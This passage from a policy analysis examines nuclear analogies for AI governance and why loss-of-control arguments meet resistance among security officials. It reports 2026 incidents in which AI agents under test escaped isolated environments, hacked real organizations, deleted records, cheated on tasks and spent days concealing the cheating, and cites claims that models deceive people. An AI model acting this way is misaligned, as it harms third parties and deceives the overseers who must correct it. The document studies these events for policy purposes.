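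Hatz argues that the nuclear record is useful despite such differences, because people can learn from it that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and because bold proposals sound less naive once people learn that governments seriously discussed international control of the bomb. This is a good defense of studying the history, but it helps less in a ten-minute briefing to a general, who will hear a claim that AI and nuclear weapons are alike. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or recommending anything, so the 43 included works can't be used to estimate how many people think the comparison is a waste of time.

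### Building it first

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. The best-known criticism of that idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025), which also uses nuclear comparisons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that satellites could easily watch a giant computing site in the American desert, that China could attack it, and that Chinese nationals would necessarily make up a large share of its top researchers. It also argues that Beijing would probably not stand by while the United States built something that could dominate China.

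The comparison holds for the scale and urgency of the effort. The Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 percent of American GDP, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that large companies are already funding the equivalent of several Manhattan Projects. They also note that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a chain reaction the next day. This story is useful for officials who think superintelligence is science fiction, although experts have also been right to dismiss plenty of ideas.

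The comparison fails because AI differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it and how easily it can be copied. In the 1940s the US government ran the laboratories and had no competitors at home, while today it would have to take over, or outbid, companies that already have the staff, chips and customers. Soviet spies stole designs from Los Alamos, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build factories to process it, and the American monopoly lasted four years. A spy who steals a finished AI model needs only chips to run it.

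Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with Los Alamos security, and that rivals would stay close behind. If so, a country could not count on building up a lead and using it to work on safety at the end, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner proposed. Some respondents to the 2026 survey disliked the Manhattan Project model because they thought it would deepen the government's reliance on a few firms. They preferred that government and industry share information.

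### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured destruction discouraged the Cold War superpowers from attacking each other because each could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a parallel called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any country that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence should expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished. The sabotage could start with spying and hidden tampering with a model's training. If that failed, rivals could move on to open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, then missile strikes, and finally a wider conflict. The paper argues that this already describes the situation between the United States and China.

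*Superintelligence Strategy* warns especially about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. Suppose a company has an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this only made overall progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The country that did this might gain the ability to disarm all others, or might lose control of the resulting AI.

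A country that races to build superintelligence might gain dominance or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so they have a reason to act even if they trust the country's intentions. This makes the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) unusual for this audience. Officials who think about threats in terms of foreign governments can take loss of control seriously as a danger that China might recklessly impose on the United States.

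Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that rivals can see each other's AI progress, that they can sabotage it, and that the sabotage won't start a war.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that used much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress might also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or be spread over many laboratories. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, since the same break-in can be used to monitor a rival or steal its work.

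False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has a 5 percent chance of being close to a breakthrough in any year, and that American agencies detect 80 percent of these cases but raise a false alarm in 20 percent of other years. In 1,000 such years, they would catch 40 of the 50 real cases and raise 190 false alarms. A government that acted on every alarm would attack a harmless project about five times out of six.

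Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks two features of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, and the other side can see the missiles coming.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections would improve visibility. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have never specified exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

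That example is weaker than it looks, because both sides would know if the American power grid went down. An AI laboratory could hand its research over to machines gradually, and people inside the company might disagree about whether it had happened.

Security officials would also find it hard to accept the gaps in cybersecurity that this visibility depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies, which helps MAIM. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favors MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also wants companies to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors. A security team would have difficulty keeping terrorists out while letting Chinese intelligence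 in, and letting it in contradicts the warnings about Chinese theft that officials have heard from other people worried about AI.

**Sabotage.** The case that sabotage would work is stronger. Large data centers are hard to hide and take three to five times as long to build underground, and the supply chain for AI chips is fragile. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary, because hackers and insiders could do enough damage. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran went on enriching uranium afterward, so Stuxnet is better evidence that sabotage can delay a program than that it can prevent one. AI development may be even harder to set back,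 because a company can keep copies of its models and code in several places and start again.

Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Rival governments can deter a nuclear power because it would lose its cities if it attacked and loses nothing by holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that MAIM works differently. A country that obeys the threat gives up its AI project, while one that defies it loses the project only if the sabotage succeeds, so a threatened country might as well continue.

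Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still has effects. A defiant country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, such as recursive self-improvement, to push it toward safer ones. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat would deter the country. The original paper goes further and allows rivals to threaten things other than AI, which would restore the penalty but also bring the countries closer to war.

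**Escalation.** According to Mazarr, MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, while MAIM is a standing threat to strike first over ambiguous evidence. The RAND analysts feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They want states to reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation, opening projects to inspection and placing data centers far from cities. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is something like an act of war, and that international norms will come to reflect this.

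Iran is a poor comparison because, unlike China, it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The change in norms is still a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, so an American or Chinese leader who bombed a data center today would look like the aggressor. The bombing would also cut off services for many ordinary customers.

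Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put odds on a similar chain of claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that, if so, Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39 percent if each is ten points higher and falling to 15 percent if each is ten points lower.

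Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hardens and disperses its own. He points to the Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, and wants data centers that can do the same. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take resilience as the main lesson of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centers to stay vulnerable, citing the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses.

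Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden leap. An official who accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons would still need to judge which forecast is more likely before deciding whether to bury a data center or leave it exposed.

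### Limits and inspectors

In Hatz's review, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is one of the most common models for an international body to oversee AI, and one of the most criticized. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is much harder to track than uranium. After Hiroshima, governments also agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but no event has produced similar agreement about AI.

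Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that records where each chip goes, cameras in data centers would confirm that chips had not moved, and chips could report their own location. They partly justify this with a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But newer models tend to have both more computing power and better algorithms, so the correlation may overstate how much restricting chips alone would hold a country back.

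Chips resemble uranium in that they are physical objects that few companies can make. But the resemblance holds only during training, because a bomb uses up its material, while a finished model can run on far fewer chips than its developers needed to train it. Hatz cites work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favor controlling chips but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in the review, is more hopeful. He studied how nuclear inspections succeeded and failed, and concluded that AI might be no harder to verify if governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early.

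Inspection also works only if rivals want a deal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to a RAND study that Hatz cites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other. If AI follows the same course, Beijing would reject terms offered only after the United States is clearly winning, which is the approach Aschenbrenner suggested.

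An agreement would need enforcement too. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about superintelligence, notes that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide moratorium in *TIME* in 2023. He said its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. An inspection regime can therefore lead to an attack, as MAIM can, although an attack to enforce a treaty would have more legitimacy than one that a single government launched on its own suspicions.

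National security professionals seem open to some limits on AI. In the 2026 survey, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 17 percent were unsure and 10 percent were opposed. Most of the 14 people who chose "Other" also gave qualified support. But when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what would reduce catastrophic AI risks, international coordination came last, with 44 percent rating it effective. Respondents may want agreements but doubt that anyone would keep them. The arms control question was also about weapons, so someone could support a ban on certain AI-guided drones and still oppose any limit on how capable a company's chatbot may become.

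### Accidents and launch decisions

Nuclear weapons can endanger the country that owns them, through a crash, a faulty warning or an officer who misunderstands an order, so this comparison with AI doesn't depend on a rival or an arms race. Hatz found a small, fairly optimistic group of papers that draw on the rules for nuclear power stations, which require operators to show that a plant is safe before they run it. Jackson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that serious failures are bound to happen eventually.

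A warhead sits in storage unless something goes wrong, while companies build AI agents to act all day. A lock that requires a code to arm a bomb therefore doesn't interfere with routine work, but similar locks on an AI agent would get in the way of what its customers bought it to do.

The survey's nuclear findings are about whether to put AI into nuclear command systems. That question is separate from the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, though people easily confuse the two. Ninety-six percent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems.

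Ninety-six percent of the national security professionals surveyed agreed that AI should be kept out of nuclear launch decisions. This was an easy question, since American policy already keeps AI out of those decisions and Biden and Xi endorsed human control over them in 2024. Support was lower for red lines on uses that militaries might want. Seventy percent would stop AI from starting military actions that could set off a war between states, 67 percent would rule out autonomous cyber operations, and 56 percent would ban lethal weapons that act without human authorization. The Senate Armed Services Committee showed a similar pattern in July 2026, when it approved language that bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but left out a proposal to keep it out of nuclear targeting.

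The finding that respondents fear an accident more than an attack comes from the written comments of a smaller group, the 42 people, mostly defense and weapons specialists, who answered the optional nuclear section. One described a false warning from AI that speeds up decisions in a crisis and leads to an unintended nuclear war. The group's rankings are consistent with this, as 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose people's tendency to trust a machine when they are short of time. Half were concerned about bringing current or near-term AI into nuclear command, while 21 percent viewed it positively. Several also worried that a weaker country would build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions.

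These professionals clearly take seriously a disaster that no adversary intends, but that doesn't mean they fear an AI with goals of its own. In their scenarios, the AI is usually wrong, and the danger comes from a tired officer who believes it. Someone who wants to discuss loss of control with them could start with unintended disasters, but would still have to persuade them that an AI might conceal something and not merely make a mistake.

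AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers focus too much on AI launching the missiles and neglect more realistic threats. It cites the publicity around a King's College London study in which AI models playing leaders in simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. A speaker who opens with that study may easily win agreement that AI should not be allowed to launch nuclear weapons, but nearly everyone in the audience already supports that rule.

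### Compton's three in a million

During the bomb project, some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues place the episode after Germany's defeat in 1945, but Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, in their foreword to the 2026 survey, place it in 1942. Speakers should probably check the date before telling the story to people who know military history.

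This comparison has the least to do with enemies or competition. The listener only has to accept that a project could destroy its own side, and that its leaders should set a limit on that risk before they learn whether the project is within it. Shanahan and Reiner say the survey was meant to find a "Compton Constant" for AI.

Twelve percent of the survey's respondents would accept a 20 percent or higher chance of catastrophe for the benefits of AI leadership, which is more than 60,000 times Compton's limit. Even respondents who answered "below 1 percent" might accept a risk thousands of times larger than his. The comparison is a little unfair, because catastrophe in the survey meant more than 10 million deaths and Compton was worried about everyone. Respondents could also weigh the risk against benefits such as new medicines. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted that competition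 would push officials toward accepting double-digit risks, and a few experienced people already seem willing to accept them.

The comparison's weak point is that physicists could calculate whether a nuclear fireball would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, but nobody can calculate the chance that an AI system escapes control. Respondents could only guess at that chance.

Compton's question also had to be answered only once, by one project under one government. AI companies face it again with each major model. If each new model carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance over 20 models would be about 18 percent. At Compton's limit, it would be about 60 in a million. An official who finds 1 percent tolerable should ask how many times the companies plan to take that chance, and who else is taking it.

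### How nuclear specialists have responded

Nuclear language gets attention. *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, called acronyms like MAIM "undeniably effective" at this, and RAND analysts published their objections within weeks. Six months later, Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collected papers on the subject by specialists in AI, international relations and national security, including James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war.

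Several of these people now work on the transition to superintelligence, which is the third and most demanding sense of being persuaded. The nuclear comparison may not be the reason. RAND has a center devoted to the geopolitics of AGI, and analysts tend to write about subjects their employers have set up centers to study. The critics also kept much of the nuclear history while rejecting the policy. Mazarr, for example, called MAIM "compelling" before arguing against it.

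Shanahan, a defense veteran, has accepted a nuclear comparison in print, using Compton to explain the survey's purpose. Nonproliferation specialists have been more critical of the IAEA model. Hatz lists strong attacks on it in several publications, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Manhattan Project veterans founded. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, objected to the model because AI is digital and hard to detect and private organizations do much of the research. His objections are practical and don't imply that AI is safe.

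None of this shows how former treaty negotiators and inspectors see the comparison. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues included officials who had been responsible for arms control, but did not publish those officials' answers separately, nor did they ask anyone whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. Negotiators might be more receptive than other audiences, because they have spent years making agreements with governments they distrusted, or less receptive, because they know how long it took to agree on details such as how to count missiles.

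## Why loss-of-control arguments meet more resistance

Nuclear specialists already worry about disasters that nobody intends, but people who warn about loss of control make a stranger claim. They say that an AI system could work very well at something its developers never wanted. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. As systems become more capable, people let them act with less supervision.
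3. A capable system with the wrong goals could do great harm if nobody corrects it.
4. By the time there is proof of such harm, it may be too late to correct the system, so governments have to act before they have proof.

The claim about goals has the best evidence. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results they can measure, and the measure is never quite what they want. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes a game-playing program that was supposed to finish a boat race but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished. The claim about supervision describes a choice people are already making, as with the Pentagon's orders to put new models into service within weeks. Experts disagree most about how much harm an uncorrected system could do, because the answer depends on systems that don't exist yet.

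Officials routinely act against enemy threats before they have proof, even though this can sound unscientific. Defense ministries buy radar before a missile lands, for example. But officials can point to a missile factory and a test range, and they have a harder time finding similar evidence for loss of control.

The resistance is easy to overstate. Most practitioners in the 2026 survey thought AI might well slip out of human control, but they ranked misuse as a much higher priority. The main thing to explain is therefore why belief in this risk leads to so little action.

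### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a nuisance to the end of the world. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), scores 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun.

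One taxonomy has three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, with economic losses below the threshold DHS uses for national-level events, and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. A booking agent that cancels a few thousand airline tickets before being shut off would be a deviation, while one that spread through hospital networks and took months to remove would probably be bounded.

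Stix and colleagues left out the gradual ceding of decisions to AI because they found it too uncertain for their method. This makes their scheme awkward to use with this audience, because the survey's respondents ranked that version of loss of control among their top threats.

Definitions of loss of control include those in a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a RAND report on emergency preparedness, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, and the Gladstone Action Plan, which the US State Department commissioned. These definitions give different answers on whether loss of control occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

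| Definition | An AI system is out of control if it | Does July 2026 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Breaks its operators' rules, exceeds its intended scope or subverts oversight, among other things | Yes |
| RAND | Escapes adequate human oversight, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Arguably |
| Singapore Consensus | Operates outside human control, with no clear way to regain it | No, since OpenAI regained control |
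| Gladstone Action Plan | Becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact | No |

Two people could agree on every fact about July and still argue about whether anyone lost control.

Security professionals also use "loss of control" to mean other things. Stix and colleagues found US military documents that use it for an adversary's seizure of a weapon, lost or stolen information, and near misses in air combat. In aviation, it can mean that a plane has left its intended flight path. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that without a shared definition, people might raise false alarms over minor failures, which would lead officials to see the whole subject as remote and speculative.

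### A danger with no enemy

National security professionals usually want to know who is behind a threat, and there may be nobody behind a loss of control. Some respondents to the survey argued that people can still manage AI systems because the systems have no will of their own. Even Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who take loss of control seriously, tend to look for an enemy. After describing the incidents of summer 2026, they ask what will happen when "an actual adversary" drives these capabilities, instead of a "confused" model trying to get a high test score.

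American criminal law has a similar difficulty. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that someone meant to get into a computer without permission. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that in many of the summer's cases no human had asked the AI agent to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. This would make the company responsible whether or not anybody intended the harm.

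National security and foreign policy professionals worry about some harms that involve no enemy, such as hurricanes and nuclear accidents. The lack of an enemy in loss-of-control scenarios seems to affect what officials can do more than what they believe. They can't deter or sanction an AI system, and many of them have spent their careers using those tools.

### The summer of 2026

Lack of evidence used to be the simplest reason to doubt loss-of-control arguments. Until July 2026, much of what researchers could show an official came from experiments, like Anthropic's blackmail test. An official could fairly reply that the researchers had set up the situation to get that result.

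OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the scale to a Senate subcommittee in September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to conceal it. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that effort.

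The test may have made this more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI's staff failed to notice the behavior for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). OpenAI says one team saw some of the behavior in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

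OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations during tests. It later identified a fourth. The models had been told that the test environment was not connected to the internet, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some records. A third stopped when it worked out that its target was real. The organizations in the first three incidents had not detected anything, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

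The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in its own tests of an Anthropic model, and *WIRED* reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped its test environment.

These cases are good evidence that developers can't reliably control what their systems pursue, and that people now let systems work for many hours without close supervision. They are weaker evidence about the risk of great harm. Under Apollo's classification, most were probably deviations, because the damage was limited and the companies could stop it once they knew about it. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

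The behavior recurred, however, when Anthropic simulated the worst of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the situation was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world.

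### Hacking, poor testing or loss of control

Most officials first treated the incidents as hacking. OpenAI had encouraged this by calling its own case an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two days after the disclosure, the White House was monitoring what Revell (2026) called a cybersecurity incident in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The House members who asked OpenAI for a briefing on August 3 sat on a cybersecurity panel. A group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

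A week later, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the letter to Anthropic described "cybersecurity incidents" that could seriously affect national security.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, said in September that AI had exposed old cybersecurity problems more than it had created new ones (Starks 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). He was talking about AI in general, not loss of control specifically, but if the problem is old, officials can keep using the remedies they already have.

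Others blamed poor testing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation of technology, told the House Oversight Committee in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". He said people had built the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and the law could require them to take reasonable care. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, made a similar point from the other side of the argument, saying companies couldn't use the excuse that their models were too strong to control if they left gaps in their own systems. Johnson notes that the companies had deliberately lowered some safeguards for the tests. This explanation has considerable merit. Anthropic itself believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

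The companies moved closer to the loss-of-control interpretation as they investigated. By late August OpenAI was calling its incident a "warning shot" and writing of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Anthropic had said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures, but it later withdrew that assessment and called them misalignment, because the models tended to explain away signs that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. It added that the models had never pursued anything beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. An AI company may gain by making its products sound formidable, but by then both companies were facing letters from Congress, and in September an advocacy group sued OpenAI.

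Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went furthest among the politicians. He opened an inquiry into OpenAI, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited warnings about existential risk (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). On September 30 he chaired a hearing titled *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, which could refer to either loss of control or misuse. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, told the senators that models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. But one of the most concrete stories at the hearing was about misuse. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which AI had helped a human attacker try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

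If missing evidence had been the main obstacle, the summer's incidents should have lowered resistance, and in Congress they seem to have done so. By December, members of both parties had outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose when AI is doing their research. Some security veterans have moved in the same direction. In September, Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, and his co-author proposed a national compact on AI with "control" as one of its main elements (Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*). But politicians respond to voters as well as to evidence, and nobody seems to have asked practitioners the 2026 survey's questions again since the incidents.

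### Who owns the problem

Officials who accept the argument may still not know whom to call. Several survey respondents said that no framework exists for acting on a warning sign. One expected that "there will be signals" but doubted that anyone would be prepared for what followed. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behavior, 48 percent of respondents said that this depended entirely on the system's setup, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible.

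The government bodies closest to owning the loss-of-control problem were the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He said its work wouldn't change, and that the renewed focus would protect people from those who wanted to use AI against them. The government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

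The American change went further, and the new name left out the word "security". In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". His department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was hard to demonstrate at the time, so the wording favored misuse risks, whether or not anyone intended that.

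The dangers that both governments named mostly involve a human wrongdoer, which fits the common view of what persuades officials. But an institute's name is weak evidence of what it works on. In July 2025 the British institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, and a year later it reported an incident from its own tests. The word "security" may have protected this research by separating it from political arguments over bias and speech, though this is a guess.

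The lack of an institutional owner can't fully explain why loss-of-control arguments meet more resistance than misuse arguments. As Danzig complained, no military service treats cyber as its own, yet officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos announcement within a day. Congress can also give an issue an owner. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is, and Hawley held his hearing in a subcommittee that usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

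### Distrust of AGI

Some officials hear loss-of-control warnings as part of a sales pitch. The warnings often come with forecasts of AGI, and the companies that make those forecasts use them to raise money. One respondent to the survey wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Others wrote that companies define AGI to suit themselves and will keep manipulating the definition to attract investment.

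This group is probably small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it a vocal minority, and 80 percent of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2035. Twenty people, however, said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. The researchers didn't publish how many of the written answers rejected the concepts outright.

People who doubt AGI can still take AI's dangers seriously. One respondent thought that "we're vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI and "vastly underestimating the risks". Someone who finds today's systems unreliable has good reason to keep people in charge of them, while someone who believes in AGI may conclude that the country should hurry to build it first.

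The loss-of-control argument also doesn't need the concept of AGI. Some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, but Stix and colleagues point out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". OpenAI describes the model behind most of the July break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. A speaker who wants to avoid the debate about hype can describe what that model did without mentioning AGI.

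### The price of the remedy

The remaining explanation is that officials reject the policy these arguments imply. If nobody can reliably control these systems, the obvious response is to stop making them more powerful for a while. Some people asked for that after the summer's incidents, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause work on new models.

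At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, gave the usual reply: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". That month President Trump dismissed doomsday warnings and cited the race with China in defending light regulation (Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Cairncross also warned against overregulating AI and cited China as a reason to work closely with industry (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). Two days earlier, he had urged chief executives to keep watch on the AI agents in critical infrastructure, so he evidently saw a danger in them (Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

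Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted the assumption about China. He asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue AI agents loose in its controlled economy. His point is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Ernst, because Beijing could strictly control how people use AI and still build more capable systems as fast as it can.

A better reply is that most of the proposed remedies were much milder than a pause. Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations and stronger monitoring throughout a model's development. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require companies to test models for dangerous hacking ability before release and to report serious incidents. These measures would delay the companies somewhat, but far less than a pause would. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, objected even to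 rules of this kind, because Congress might take two or three years to write them and the technology would have changed by then.

Of the proposed reasons for resistance, objection to the remedy has the best support in what officials said after the incidents. It also explains how a person can believe in the danger and do little about it, which the other reasons don't. Ernst didn't deny that AI agents were dangerous, and she wanted stronger safeguards, but she objected to falling behind.

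Officials seem readier to accept a costly restriction when they can aim it at a foreign rival than when it would apply mainly to American companies. Cost alone can't explain their resistance to loss-of-control arguments, because the June export controls on Anthropic's best models also imposed a considerable cost on an American company in the middle of a race.

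## Loss of control restated as accident and emergency planning

Officials who resist warnings about runaway AI already plan for plane crashes, blackouts and battles that move too fast to follow. A few people have restated the warning in those terms, so officials can prepare for losing control of an AI system without first agreeing that it might have goals of its own. Richard Danzig described the danger as a series of accidents, and researchers at the RAND Corporation as an emergency to rehearse. Respondents to the 2026 survey had a similar worry, which they saw as a problem of military command.

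### Danzig's accidents

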